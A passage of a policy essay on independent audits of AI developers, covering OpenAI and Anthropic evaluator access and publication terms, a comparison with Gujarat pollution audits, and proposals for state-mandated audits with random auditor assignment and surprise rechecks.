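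OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, was unconvinced in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), mostly because OpenAI has the final say over so much of what the assessors may examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the four were good choices and was glad that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

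An earlier pilot gives some reason to expect that even limited access can produce useful results. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, CNA reports. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a summary.

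### Who pays, who sets the scope and what outsiders learn

Developers worry that auditors will pass secrets to competitors, but auditors may need the same information to judge the danger, according to a person familiar with past dealings cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Reuters' sources also said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, after their chief executives had publicly endorsed independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

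Anthropic has since created three tiers of access for outside evaluators, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is in the top tier, and six of its people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and evaluators can publicly object to them.

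The table compares two of these arrangements with the audits in Gujarat.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the auditor may report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The state regulator | Readings, to the regulator |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, at random | A central fund, at a flat rate | The state regulator | Readings, to the regulator, with surprise repeat measurements |
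| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; AI companies supply access and computing | METR chooses its methods; customer data, legal advice and model architecture are off limits | Findings, to the public, with narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI decides on access | Findings on released models, to the public, with redactions |

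Evaluators who refuse fees avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still have to worry about whether developers will invite them back, as METR admitted after the Hugging Face inquiry. The Gujarat auditors had much the same worry about their customers. None of the AI arrangements assigns evaluators to developers at random or has a second team repeat part of the work unannounced.

Publication terms have improved quickly. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about its June 2026 evaluation of a new OpenAI model. By November, METR could publish findings about Anthropic that the company could not veto. Developers can still withdraw an invitation to audit.

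### Audits required by law

Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year from 2028, under a law its governor signed in July 2026. In September, California's governor signed a law creating a state framework for independent AI auditing. Neither law has led to an audit yet, so nobody knows whether these laws make developers safer.

The Gujarat trial suggests that if each developer picks and pays its own auditor, auditors who find little wrong will tend to get more work. A state could instead keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random and pay them from a levy on developers. A randomly assigned team might sometimes be poorly qualified, because there are so few developers and so few people who understand their systems. Surprise rechecks would be easier to introduce. A second team could repeat a tenth of the first team's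 tests, and the state could publish how often their results differed.

The law also has to specify what auditors should examine. If it requires them to check only whether a developer follows its own published framework, developers with vague frameworks will pass most easily. Macrae (2026), in *Systemic AI Safety*, offers a better starting point, though he wrote it for hospitals and other healthcare organisations that use AI. He lists questions under four headings: detecting harm, sharing information, investigating causes, and assigning responsibility for improvement. Most cover both how something will happen and who will do it. For example, he asks who will decide when a warning sign has crossed the threshold for action, and who will make sure that improvements take place.

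No one has tested whether the questions predict safety, and an organisation can answer all of them with documents alone. They become much more demanding if the auditor also checks each answer at the other two levels. For example, a developer might say that a committee reviews staff concerns about a model. The auditor would then check that the committee has met, choose ten concerns that employees raised during the year, and ask those employees what happened to each.
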